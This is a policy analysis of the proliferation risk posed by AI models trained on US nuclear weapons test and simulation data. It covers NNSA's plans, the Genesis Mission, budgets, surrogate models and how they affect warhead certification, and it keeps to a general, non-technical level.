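# Proliferation risk from AI models trained on US nuclear weapons simulation and test data

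## What data does the United States hold on nuclear weapons, and what does training an AI on it mean?

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy that designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Over eight decades, NNSA and its predecessors have built up a large body of classified information about how those warheads work, including computer programs, measurements from test explosions, laboratory results and factory records. NNSA now wants to train AI models on this information. An AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has a copy of the file and the matching software has the model. A model trained on weapons data may therefore contain some of the same information, in a form that a thief could copy.

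### From test explosions to simulation

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear test explosions between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). At the height of the Cold War, it exploded about one weapon a week in the Nevada desert. Designers used measurements from the tests to revise their designs. In *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016) call the tests "final exams" for both the scientists and the warheads.

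In 1992 Congress passed a nine-month moratorium on explosive nuclear tests, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. Bill Clinton extended it the next year, and in 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions of any size. The Senate has never approved the treaty, but the United States has not resumed explosive testing in the more than three decades since the moratorium began.

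The pause in testing left the weapons laboratories needing another way to judge whether warheads would still work as they aged and suppliers stopped making the original materials. Their solution was stockpile stewardship, which means keeping warheads safe and reliable through simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection, without nuclear explosive tests. Reis, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programmes at the time, and his fellow planners estimated that it would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme had cost, and would need computers 10,000 times faster than the best of 1993. Many people doubted that it would work. In 1999 Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, all former senior national security officials, told the Senate that the programme was not yet mature enough for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing.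 By 2015 the laboratories had nonetheless completed 19 annual assessments of the stockpile, according to the Department of Energy (2015).

Three laboratories do the scientific work. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosive. The government set up Livermore in 1952 to give Los Alamos a competitor, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Sandia, which became a separate organisation in 1949, does the engineering that turns a nuclear explosive into a usable weapon. Certification, the laboratories' formal judgement that a warhead will work as required, now relies on simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and results from past nuclear tests.

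The halt on explosive testing has held, although in autumn 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to "start testing" nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons and constantly does so in non-explosive ways. Later statements from the administration did not settle what the president had meant. The fiscal 2027 budget request has no line for nuclear weapons tests (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2026). The underground explosion that NNSA set off in Nevada on 30 September 2026 was chemical and was intended to improve the detection of other countries' tests (NNSA, 2026).

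But NNSA's administrator, Williams (2026), told Congress in April that the agency would no longer be "solely" a scientific stewardship organisation and would focus on producing weapons. He requested $27.4 billion for that work, up from the $19.9 billion requested two years earlier. Faster design tools are more useful to a faster weapons programme, which is a large part of AI's appeal to NNSA.

### What the records contain

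The weapons codes, the computer programs that simulate the physics of a nuclear weapon, are at the centre of the collection. A code is mostly general physics and numerical methods. To simulate a particular warhead, it also needs an input file describing the warhead's shape and materials, and tables of how those materials behave. Each run outputs a record of what the simulated weapon did. The laboratories can produce as much of this output as their computers allow, and Livermore's El Capitan was the fastest computer in the world at the end of 2025.

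The test archive, by contrast, does not grow. It consists of records and measurements from past nuclear tests and related classified experiments. Slides from Los Alamos (Webster, 2012) count 839 tests underground, 210 in the atmosphere and 5 underwater. The total includes 24 conducted jointly with Britain. The United States would rather keep the advantage this archive gives it over other nuclear powers. Specialists questioned for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the country returned to full testing, others would follow and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

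Since 1992 the laboratories have added other kinds of data. One machine at Los Alamos X-rays mock implosions that use another metal in place of plutonium. In Nevada, teams compress real plutonium in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, and the Z machine at Sandia produce, on a tiny scale, some of the extreme conditions inside an exploding weapon. Reis and colleagues report that the instruments on the implosion experiments are far more precise than those of the testing era. But none of these experiments reproduces a whole weapon going off.

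The United States also holds data on materials, including equations of state (how a material's pressure depends on its density and temperature), opacities (how readily radiation passes through it) and neutron cross sections (how likely its atoms are to react with a passing neutron). These data also include decades of work on how plutonium ages. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that the plutonium cores of most warhead types would last 85 years or more, but Reis and colleagues caution that ten years later there were still no complete data on old plutonium under the full force of an explosive drive.

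Finally, the classified library at Los Alamos holds tens of millions of documents, films, photographs and sheets of microfiche on the creation and testing of nuclear weapons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *National Security Then & Now* (2024). The laboratory also has files from Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado plant that made most of the country's plutonium cores. Information on weapon design has its own legal category, Restricted Data. In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud computing environment for Secret-level Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026).

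These collections are not entirely separate, because designers used test data to calibrate the simulation codes. A nuclear weapon amplifies energy in stages, starting from ordinary explosive, and fissioning a kilogram of plutonium releases roughly 20 million times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. A small error in simulating an early stage can therefore become a large error in the final yield. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains that the early codes also simplified the weapon's geometry because of the limits of contemporary computers, and that their predictions were unreliable until designers calibrated them.

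Calibrating a code means adjusting its free parameters until it reproduces the measurements from a real test. The result is a "baseline", which an NNSA glossary defines as a weapon model that matches the available data as closely as possible. Scientists may also choose the values in the materials tables to best fit underground test results, according to a National Academies glossary. Calibration works well for small departures from a tested design. The methods are not predictive outside that range, and they may become invalid if the weapon's design, manufacturing process or even age changes, according to the National Academies' 2023 study.

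A calibrated weapons code is partly a compressed record of the tests behind it, because the settings that make it agree with reality came from test explosions. Much of the basic physics, by contrast, is established theory that any competent physicist can look up.

### Weights, training and inference

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It can be written as *y = f(x; w)*, where *x* is the input (such as a question or a description of a component), *y* is the output and *w* is the set of weights. Training means showing the model many examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusting *w* to reduce the gap. The training data shape *w*, but the trained model does not need the data to run.

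Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. For example, a laboratory can take a general language model, which was trained on text and code and can answer questions and write programs, and train it further on physics reports. Inference is using the finished model to produce outputs from inputs, which does not change its weights.

*Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025) describes Chandler, a prototype language model that the three laboratories built in 2025. Each laboratory kept its own data on site and trained a copy of the model on them. After each round, software averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back to the laboratories for the next round. Sharing weights this way let each laboratory's model learn from records that the laboratory could not see.

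The method is attractive because weights could carry useful learning from one laboratory to another, but they could also carry it to somebody else. The Chandler team plans more research to ensure that the model does not memorise or replicate its training data. Memorisation here means storing particular training data in the weights so that the model can later reproduce it. This is the crudest way a secret could leak from a model. A model can also learn general rules and relationships without storing any single document, and useful training is meant to do this.

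### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

"AI trained on nuclear secrets" can describe very different things, and some of them involve no training on secrets at all.

A surrogate model is a fast machine-learned approximation of a slow simulation. A laboratory runs a weapons code many times with varied inputs and trains a model to predict the output directly from the input. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), a plan from NNSA's simulation programme, says surrogates can be up to a thousand times faster, with limited loss of accuracy. NNSA already uses them in stockpile simulations, according to the Department of Energy's overview page *AI*. Training a good model typically takes tens of thousands to millions of examples. The United States has data from only 1,054 tests, so the codes have to supply the rest. When a surrogate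 is trained on simulations of a real warhead, its weights encode the relation between the warhead's design and its behaviour. Because designers calibrated the code against tests, the surrogate also inherits some of that calibration.

A language model fine-tuned on classified documents also has secrets in its weights. Ahrens and colleagues listed building such a model as a goal for fiscal 2024. They wanted to tune existing models with classified data to create a "knowledge assistant" for weapons designers that would also help new recruits learn what their predecessors had done. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation office, has since said that the agency will need a lasting ability "to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". Sandia described the data used for the Chandler prototype only as unique to each laboratory and hard to share,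 so it is unclear whether Chandler was trained on classified records.

Terrier, a chatbot on the classified network at Los Alamos, instead searches more than two million documents and answers questions with results from the relevant ones, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Bartman (2026), in *Fetching for knowledge*, reports that cataloguing the laboratory's records by hand would have taken one person about 2,000 years, so Terrier's builders had language models summarise and index them. The summaries and index are as sensitive as the documents, but they are stored in a database, and looking up a document does not change the model's weights. Someone who stole only the language model would get no secrets from those files, and the laboratory can still restrict each document to people with the right clearance and a need to know. Fine-tuning removes that document-by-document control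 because it blends all the documents into one set of weights.

The case that drew the most public attention, a commercial model running on a classified computer, puts the least at stake in the weights. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer that all three weapons laboratories share and that had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The weights had come from outside. An OpenAI representative brought them to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with an armed escort, according to Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a passage of which appears in a post by van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Scientists may type secrets into such a system, and the laboratory has to protect those conversations. But this is inference, and the weights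 remain the ones that OpenAI supplied. (The briefcases do make one thing vivid: a frontier model of 2025 was small enough to carry.)

Only the surrogate model and the fine-tuned language model, then, put classified information into the weights. But a laboratory can easily turn a commercial model into a fine-tuned one by training it further on the laboratory's own reports or on its scientists' past conversations with the model. The weights then contain the laboratory's information as well as what the model learned from the vendor's training.

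### Horizontal and vertical proliferation

A stolen copy of the model could work against the test ban's aims of limiting both horizontal proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to states that lack them) and vertical proliferation (the growth or improvement of existing arsenals). Clinton appealed to both aims when he defended the ban in 1996, saying it would hinder the nuclear powers from developing more advanced weapons and limit other states' ability to acquire any. A state without weapons has no test results of its own with which to calibrate a simulation code. A state with a smaller test record than America's might use the model to check or improve designs that it cannot test.

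NNSA's official missions include maintaining the stockpile and preventing the spread of the materials or knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons. Training a model on weapons data serves the first mission but may endanger the second. NNSA therefore has to judge when the gains to the stockpile outweigh the chance that another state learns something from a copied model that it could not have learned otherwise. Those gains should include only what training adds beyond a tool like Terrier or a commercial model with no added training, since NNSA already has both without putting any secrets into the weights.

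## What has NNSA said it will do with AI?

By early 2024, NNSA had published a plan to train AI models on classified weapons data. Since then it has obtained funding for the work, a commercial model on a classified supercomputer, and a cloud system authorized to handle Restricted Data. It has not announced a finished model trained on classified weapons data.

### The simulation programme's strategy

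The plan came from Advanced Simulation and Computing, the NNSA programme that maintains the weapons codes and buys the supercomputers that run them. Ahrens and colleagues from the three laboratories and NNSA headquarters wrote it in 2023, and NNSA posted it in March 2024. They wanted to use AI at every stage of a warhead's life. Designers would use it to explore options that had required too much computing to simulate. Factories would use it to screen parts for defects. Engineers who inspect ageing warheads would use a large general-purpose model "extended with a corpus of classified nuclear weapons data" to help trace defects to their causes.

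The strategy therefore planned two uses for a model trained on secrets: this inspection tool and the assistant for weapons designers scheduled for fiscal 2024. That fiscal year ended more than two years ago, and neither the later Genesis documents nor the simulation chapter of the latest budget request mentions a finished assistant. Terrier, the Los Alamos search chatbot, now does much of what the assistant was meant to do. The laboratories may have decided that search was enough, or they may have built the assistant without disclosing it.

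Ahrens and colleagues expected to retrain their models often, as new simulations and experiments produced more data. (Each retraining would create another set of weights to protect.) For decisions with grave consequences, they would keep a human in the loop or restrict AI to validated solutions until there were better ways to check the models. They were also wary of vendors, though this wariness later faded. They planned to borrow heavily from industry, but thought that the need to protect national security data challenged "the use of entirely open or commercial solutions".

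### The Genesis Mission and the request for information

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI. It aims to double what American research achieves within ten years, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The order directs the Department of Energy to build a shared platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers to a huge collection of federal scientific data, according to *Crosscuts*, a chapter of the department's fiscal 2027 budget request. Most of the mission is civilian, covering areas such as new drugs, fusion power and the electricity grid. But the department also owns the nuclear weapons records, and it has applied the order's call for federal data to them.

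NNSA responded within a week, issuing a request for information on 1 December. Such a request asks outsiders for ideas and does not commit the agency to anything. NNSA (2025) addressed it to AI developers, cloud companies, think tanks and universities, and gave them until 23 January 2026 to reply. It asked about building and running AI in classified settings, preparing training data, developing models, and the terms on which partners might take part. The announcement linked this work to both "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" and nonproliferation.

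According to a summary by the contract-tracking site HigherGov, NNSA's notice *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025) asked what companies could offer for fine-tuning and training models in classified settings. It also asked how to combine general-purpose AI with specialised models that use NNSA's data, and about ways to anonymise sensitive data. A company that answered these questions fully would explain how to put classified information into a model's weights.

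NNSA added that it wanted partners to help develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", but did not explain the term. The Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds civilian research, used the same adjective that week in a separate request about laboratory data, *Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025). Congress had already set aside money for "self-improving" models in a tax and spending law earlier in 2025. The word could mean something modest, such as a model that the laboratories retrain whenever new simulations or experiments finish. It could also mean AI systems that choose the experiments, run the codes and train their own successors on the results. In either case, if the data came from weapons work, the weights would take in more classified information with each round of training.

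### Two lists of challenges

In February 2026 the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* listed 26 challenges, each with a proposed AI solution. Eight belong to NNSA. The most important for proliferation is "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research". It concerns an archive of more than eight decades of records from classified experiments and weapon tests, and from unclassified nuclear science. Much of this material exists only as written notes, print or photographs. The department proposed software that would convert it into "searchable, simulation-ready datasets".

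"Simulation-ready" is the more ambitious part of that phrase. A search tool only has to recognise the words in a report, but a weapons code needs the object's three-dimensional shape, divided into a mesh of small cells. The proposed software would infer shapes from old drawings, build the meshes automatically and link them to the results of past tests. The department wrote that AI tools would be able to use the output, but did not write that it would train a model on it. Still, designs paired with test results are what a machine-learning team needs for training. Even if no one trained a model on them, they would be more useful to a thief than a room full of microfiche.

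In the February list, the department also promised a "revolution in weapons design and production". It wanted a "twin" of the whole nuclear weapons complex, a computer model that connects the design laboratories to the factories. The twin would draw on historical design and production data and use surrogate models to improve designs and manufacturing together. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would invent and test ways of purifying plutonium and pass only the best to scientists for review. Other AI tools would set up and run large simulation campaigns on their own.

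The Department of Energy later issued a longer, undated list, *Genesis Mission*, with 33 challenges and contributions from more than 15 federal agencies. One new entry, "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems", covers conventional and nuclear weapons, and the Departments of Energy and War will pursue it together. AI would translate a weapon's requirements into a simulation set-up, generate the mesh, propose the most informative tests and sort the results so that experts see the most important ones first. Designers would monitor and steer the process.

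The department expects these tools to cut development time for components and whole weapons "from years to months", but it gives no worked example to support the figure. The same entry lists large metal castings and forgings as a bottleneck, which better software can only partly relieve. The department says the hurry is necessary because adversaries intend to speed up their own weapons work.

The revised list omits the archive challenge, but other entries still mention historical weapons information. In an entry on experiments, design and production, AI agents would use "historical and acquired nuclear-stockpile relevant information" to compare designs and plan manufacturing. The February version of an entry on tracing the origin of nuclear material or of an exploded device relied on NNSA's "nuclear test archives", while the revised version refers instead to NNSA's "nuclear weapons design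 history".

The archive work itself has probably survived, because NNSA pays for it through a budget line called Archiving and Support, which preserves nuclear test records. *Weapons Activities*, the main weapons chapter of the Department of Energy's fiscal 2027 budget request, would raise that line from $22.7 million to $40.8 million. NNSA projects spending $42 million to $44 million a year on it from 2028 to 2031. It wants AI to help digitise paper, film and microfiche, and to index weapons documents in a central, searchable database. The revised list is undated, so it is unclear whether the budget request came before or after it, but the planned increase suggests that the work will continue.

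However, the budget line covers only the "searchable" part of February's promise. NNSA's description of the budget line does not include inferring shapes or building meshes. That work may have moved to the new design challenge, which automates meshing. It may also overlap with a separate effort in NNSA's Assessment Science programme to expand a suite of computer models of past nuclear tests. For fiscal 2027, that programme plans more studies of test data, focusing on designs outside the current stockpile.

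In neither list does the department discuss what would follow if somebody copied one of the finished models.

### From stewardship to production

The new emphasis on faster design fits the shift towards production that Williams described to Congress in April. "NNSA is a production organization," he said in a later interview (Salem 2026, *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'*). He said the United States "slept for almost 30 years" after the Cold War while Russia, China and North Korea improved their arsenals. He called the science of stockpile stewardship essential, but said it had come "at the expense of production".

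NNSA's budget request includes plans to run seven warhead modernisation programmes at once and to be able to make 80 plutonium cores a year as close to 2030 as possible. Its weapons budget would grow by 35 per cent and its nonproliferation budget by 1 per cent, according to the Department of Energy. A new programme called Rapid and Advanced Capabilities would receive $499 million. It combines activities that had $145 million in the regular 2026 budget, plus $160 million of one-off money. The programme is to bring two new weapon designs to advanced ground testing in fiscal 2027.

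The Department of Energy has written that AI in manufacturing and certification might "drastically reduce the time to field a new weapon system". The budget request also includes money for simplified models that run faster than full simulations, so designers can compare options sooner. These models don't have to use machine learning, but a machine-learned surrogate is an obvious way to build one.

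The shift affects proliferation risk as well as the pace of work. In stewardship, scientists check whether a known warhead will still function, so a surrogate only has to be accurate close to a tested design. A team comparing new designs needs a model that is accurate across a wider range of designs, and to train one it would have to simulate many weapons that the United States has never built. The weights of that model would probably hold more design knowledge than those of a model made for stewardship.

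### What is already running

When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced o3's arrival on Venado in August 2025, it said scientists would use the supercomputer to study how plutonium ages and to develop guardrails against biological threats, among other security problems. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, said the agency was already using its computers to support AI in analysing diagnostic data, planning experiments and running its facilities. Los Alamos also said that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications.

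The announcement does not mention training or fine-tuning on weapons data. The hardware would not prevent it, since Venado's 2,560 Nvidia chips can train models as well as run them. But o3 is proprietary, and the laboratory did not say whether its agreement with OpenAI allows fine-tuning.

Amazon's role began in January 2026, when its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, started work on a $10 million pilot for NNSA called the "Genesis Demonstrator". The pilot is part of a $30 million contract that runs until 2027. NNSA's weapons budget pays for the pilot, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the pilot would "rapidly validate core AI concepts" in a classified cloud and help NNSA design the larger Genesis effort. The statement did not specify the concepts or the data.

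The cloud for Secret-level Restricted Data followed on 30 June 2026. It is the first authorised for such data across the whole agency, and NNSA wants it to connect laboratories and factories that have worked on separate systems. The agency described shared engineering tools as already available there and its first Genesis work as still to come. In July, Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, said NNSA would combine shared AI infrastructure with research challenges specific to its own mission, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026).

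At an Amazon conference on the day NNSA announced the cloud, Williams explained why he relies on companies. He said that Gil brings industry into the Genesis Mission, while his own job is "to run the dark side of that". FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026) reports his argument that NNSA was the world's leading customer for high-performance computers for 30 years, because it needed to simulate thermonuclear explosions. In AI, industry spends far more than the government, so the government can no longer set the terms. Williams compared AI to a river in which companies are in the fast water in the middle. An agency that builds its own closed-off system drifts towards the bank, and industry has moved on by the time it finishes.

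This is a reasonable argument for buying rather than building. In 2023, however, NNSA's own simulation staff took nearly the opposite view, citing the secrecy of the data as a reason not to depend entirely on commercial products. Williams said he was making sure that NNSA protects its assets, but always keeping pace with industry leaves less time to study each new system before classified data goes into it.

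### The money

NNSA's largest single sum for AI came from the Working Families Tax Cut Act, the 2025 budget reconciliation law. The act gave NNSA $3.885 billion, including $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI". NNSA assigned $106 million of the AI money to a new budget line, Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security, and the other $9 million to computer systems and software.

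For fiscal 2027 NNSA requested $30 million for the new line. It expects to ask for about $81 million in 2028 and to stay near that level until 2031. The dip in 2027 therefore looks like a pause while the agency spends the one-off grant, not a loss of interest. The line has four purposes:

- secure infrastructure for AI that protects national security information;
- AI to speed up design, manufacturing and certification;
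- AI-assisted discovery of materials for the stockpile;
- dedicated AI computers at the necessary levels of classification.

NNSA says 2027 is the second year of its "high priority" AI pilot projects and that several will move into "early production use", which means weapons staff would start to rely on them for real work.

The new AI line is part of Advanced Simulation and Computing, for which NNSA requested $909.8 million, up from $866 million. About 3 per cent of the programme's budget would go to the AI line. Most of the rest pays for the weapons codes, the physics models behind them and the supercomputers. A separate equipment list includes $70 million in 2027 for "secure AI compute capabilities" at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State. That is more than twice the amount in the AI line, so other parts of the budget must cover at least some of it.

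The department's wider count of AI spending shows $118.3 million for NNSA's weapons account in fiscal 2025, $219.8 million in 2026 and $161.6 million in the 2027 request. These totals include purchases of ordinary commercial AI tools. Even the 2026 figure, the largest, is about 1 per cent of that year's weapons budget.

A low AI budget is poor evidence that NNSA has no sensitive models or will not have them soon. The United States has already paid for the expensive parts of a weapons model, which are the codes, the test results and the supercomputers, and fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than creating one.

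Congress does not seem to have paid much attention to the AI budget lines. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* gives examples of what members discussed at hearings on the request, including plutonium production, construction costs and nuclear testing, but not AI. The public argument over Genesis money has been about civilian science. In November 2026 Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

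### What NNSA has trained, deployed or only planned

The table sorts the main projects by how far along they are and by what NNSA and its laboratories have disclosed about training AI models on classified weapons data.

| Project | Status | Training on classified weapons data |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant for weapons designers | Planned for fiscal 2024; no announced result | Part of the plan |
| Surrogate models in stockpile simulations | In use | Likely for some; no public account of the data |
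| Chandler, the three laboratories' shared language model | Prototype, 2025 | Unclear |
| Terrier, the Los Alamos document chatbot | In use | Not needed, because it searches the files |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | In use since August 2025 | None announced |
| Amazon's Genesis Demonstrator | Pilot since January 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Cloud for Secret-level Restricted Data | In service; Genesis work to follow | Not disclosed |
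| AI for Nuclear Security pilots | Second year in fiscal 2027 | Not disclosed |
| AI cataloguing of the archive | In use at Los Alamos; expansion planned | Cataloguing only, so far as disclosed |
| Weapon design in months | Planned | Not disclosed |
| "Self-improving" models | Request for ideas | Implied by the plan to use NNSA's data |

None of these is a confirmed case of a model trained on classified weapons data. The surrogates come closest, because a surrogate for a whole warhead simulation must have been trained on classified runs. But a surrogate can also replace one piece of general physics inside a larger code, in which case its training data may contain nothing classified. NNSA has not published enough to tell which kind it uses.

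NNSA's silence is open to interpretation. NNSA publicised the arrival of o3 and the opening of the cloud, so it might be expected to publicise a model of its own. But it has good reason to keep quiet about a working weapons model, and it has had public plans to build one since 2023. It now has the computers and the money, and some of its pilot projects are due to enter regular use during the fiscal year that began in October 2026. At least one laboratory has probably already trained a model on classified weapons data, and it is even more likely that one will have done so within the next year or two.

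The announcements also leave out much that an outsider would need to assess the danger. NNSA has not said which parts of the test archive it would use for training, how large the models would be, how many copies the sites would hold or who would own the trained models. If NNSA fine-tunes a company's model on classified records, the new weights contain both the company's trade secrets and the government's weapons secrets, and NNSA has not said publicly who may keep a copy.

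## What does machine learning add to weapons simulation and certification?

Machine learning mainly adds speed. A detailed run of a weapons code can take many hours. A model trained on the code's output can approximate the result in a fraction of a second, so designers can compare far more options. Language models save staff time by setting up runs, launching them and sorting the results. New evidence about how a real warhead behaves still has to come from laboratory experiments and past nuclear tests, not from either kind of model. Every approximation also adds an error that the laboratories have to allow for when they certify a weapon.

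### How a surrogate model works

Call the slow code *F* and the surrogate that imitates it *f*. Building and using one takes five steps:

1. Choose the inputs to vary, written *x*, and a range for each.
2. Run *F* on a sample of inputs spread across those ranges, and record the results.
3. Adjust the surrogate's weights, *w*, until its outputs are as close as possible to the code's.
4. Compare *f* with *F* on runs held back from training.
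5. Query *f* instead of *F*.

In step 3, "close" usually means a small average squared error. With *N* training runs, the computer looks for the weights that minimise

(1/*N*) × Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*) − *F*(*x*ᵢ)]²

Squaring the errors stops positive and negative ones from cancelling, and it makes one large error count for more than several small ones. Step 4 is necessary because a model with enough weights can match its training runs almost perfectly and still be wrong between them.

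A car maker, for example, might want to compare a million versions of a bumper using a crash simulation that takes 10 hours per run. Simulating every version would take 10 million hours of computing. Its engineers could instead run the simulation 1,000 times, which takes 10,000 hours, and train a surrogate model on the results. If the surrogate predicts each result in 10 milliseconds, it can evaluate a million versions in 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

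Each query to the surrogate is 3.6 million times faster than a run of the code, but the whole study is only about 1,000 times faster because its total time includes the training runs. If the engineers had wanted to compare just 500 bumpers, running the code 500 times would have been better than training a surrogate.

A surrogate is worth building when someone needs to run a great many similar simulations. *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport* (2026) lists the usual reasons for doing this when simulating how radiation moves through matter: searching for the best design, testing a range of settings, and working out how uncertain inputs affect the result. Weapons designers need to do all three.

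The saving also depends on how much of the program the surrogate replaces. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a simulation of stars in which nuclear reactions took up 59.5 per cent of the running time. A neural network made that part 3.14 to 3.45 times faster, but the rest ran at its old speed, so the whole simulation would have been only about 1.7 times faster. Even a network that took no time to run could not have made it more than 2.5 times faster. This matters for interpreting the 2023 strategy's figure of up to a thousand times, since Ahrens and colleagues did not explain which simulations they had in mind or whether they had counted the training runs.

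### Margins and uncertainties

Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories must write to the Secretary of Energy to say whether the country's warheads are still safe and would still work. They must also give their opinion on whether nuclear testing needs to resume to be sure of this. Since 2001 the laboratories have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to help make these judgements, according to a 2009 National Academies review.

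A warhead works in stages, and each stage has to perform well enough to set off the next. The margin, *M*, is the gap between the performance the laboratory expects from a stage and the minimum the stage needs. The uncertainty, *U*, is how far off the laboratory's estimate might be. If the ratio *M*/*U* is well above 1, the stage should work even if the estimate is rather wrong, but if the ratio is close to 1, an error in the estimate could hide a failure. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, a Livermore paper, describes this method as a principal measure of weapon performance.

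Suppose that a stage has a margin of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, in whatever units suit it. The ratio is 2.5. Now the laboratory replaces the slow code with a surrogate whose own error is 3. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the sides of a right-angled triangle do:

*U* = √(4² + 3²) = 5

The ratio falls to 10/5 = 2. Nothing about the warhead has changed, but the laboratory has a weaker case that it will work.

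It is optimistic to assume that the code's errors and the surrogate's errors are independent. A code is least reliable far from the tested designs and a surrogate is least reliable far from its training runs, so both could be badly wrong in the same direction for an unusual design. In the worst case the errors add up, which raises *U* to 7 and lowers the ratio to about 1.4.

A surrogate can also help to measure *U*. Nobody knows the exact value of every input, such as how much an old part has changed. A laboratory can measure the effect of this uncertainty by running the simulation thousands of times with slightly different inputs and seeing how widely the results spread. With a slow code, that often takes too much computing time, and the laboratory has to guess the spread from a few runs. A surrogate is fast enough to do all the runs. The measured spread may be larger than the guess, but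 it is a better basis for certification. The surrogate cannot reveal errors in the code, because training copies those errors into it.

Plutonium ageing is a good candidate for study with surrogates. According to JASON (2026), a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, tests before 2010 found no degradation that would affect a weapon's performance, but some effects of ageing have appeared since. Weapons differ in how much ageing they can undergo before it uses up too much of their margin. JASON considers understanding these effects essential, both for the annual certification and for deciding how soon NNSA must make new plutonium cores or reuse old ones. A surrogate would let the laboratories explore many possible ageing effects in every warhead type, but they would still need measurements on old plutonium to establish which effects are real.

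*Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a 2006 Sandia white paper by Pilch, Trucano and Helton, treats simulation as one component of a broader process. In 2009 the National Academies called that process "a sound and valuable framework". But they also found that the laboratories had not finished identifying the thresholds that each weapon must meet, that the method relied on expert judgement, and that the laboratories needed better ways to combine uncertainties from different sources. The laboratories may have improved on this in the 17 years since, but each surrogate adds another uncertainty for them to combine.

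### What unclassified experiments have found

The best public evidence on these tools comes from research on laser fusion. In a typical experiment, lasers make a small capsule of hydrogen fuel implode until its atoms fuse. The physics overlaps with that of nuclear weapons, the simulations take a lot of computing power, and real experiments are scarce.

*Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate, a neural network that approximates a fusion code. The researchers trained it on 70 per cent of a million runs of the code and held back the rest. It predicted 12 results, such as the energy released, from the shape of the laser pulse and a description of the fuel pellet. The network was small by modern standards, and its average error was 1.4 per cent.

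That figure measures how well the surrogate matches the code. To test the surrogate against real experiments, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues trained it further on 70 per cent of the 300 laser shots on record. Its error on the remaining shots was 8 per cent, nearly six times its error against the code. Noisy measurements explain some of the gap, but the comparison shows that judging a surrogate only against the code that trained it would be misleading.

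The same team then trained a second model to propose a laser pulse that would produce a desired set of results. Starting with 60 pulses that already performed well, they used the model to look for versions that would get 10 per cent more energy from the fuel without using more laser energy. When they checked the proposals with the original code, the average increase was 17.7 per cent. Nobody has yet fired the new pulses at a real pellet.

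Other researchers have used AI agents to run the simulations. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents built at the three weapons laboratories with funding from the NNSA programme that pays for the weapons codes. After a user describes a goal in plain English, one agent plans the work, another edits the input file for a fusion code, and another submits jobs to the supercomputer and restarts any that fail. The agents can then train a surrogate on the results and use it to choose the next designs.

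Training a surrogate with five inputs typically took about 3,000 simulations and an hour on four processors. An earlier version of the tool took about two microseconds per query, compared with about five minutes for the simulation code, making it roughly 150 million times faster. In one trial, an agent used the surrogate's graphs to pick 20 new designs, and repeated this nine times. By the last round, all 20 passed the threshold for ignition, the point at which the fuel's burn sustains itself. Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional search program would also have succeeded and that the trial took place entirely in simulation. To use the system for real experiments, they would still have to calibrate it against measurements and estimate its errors.

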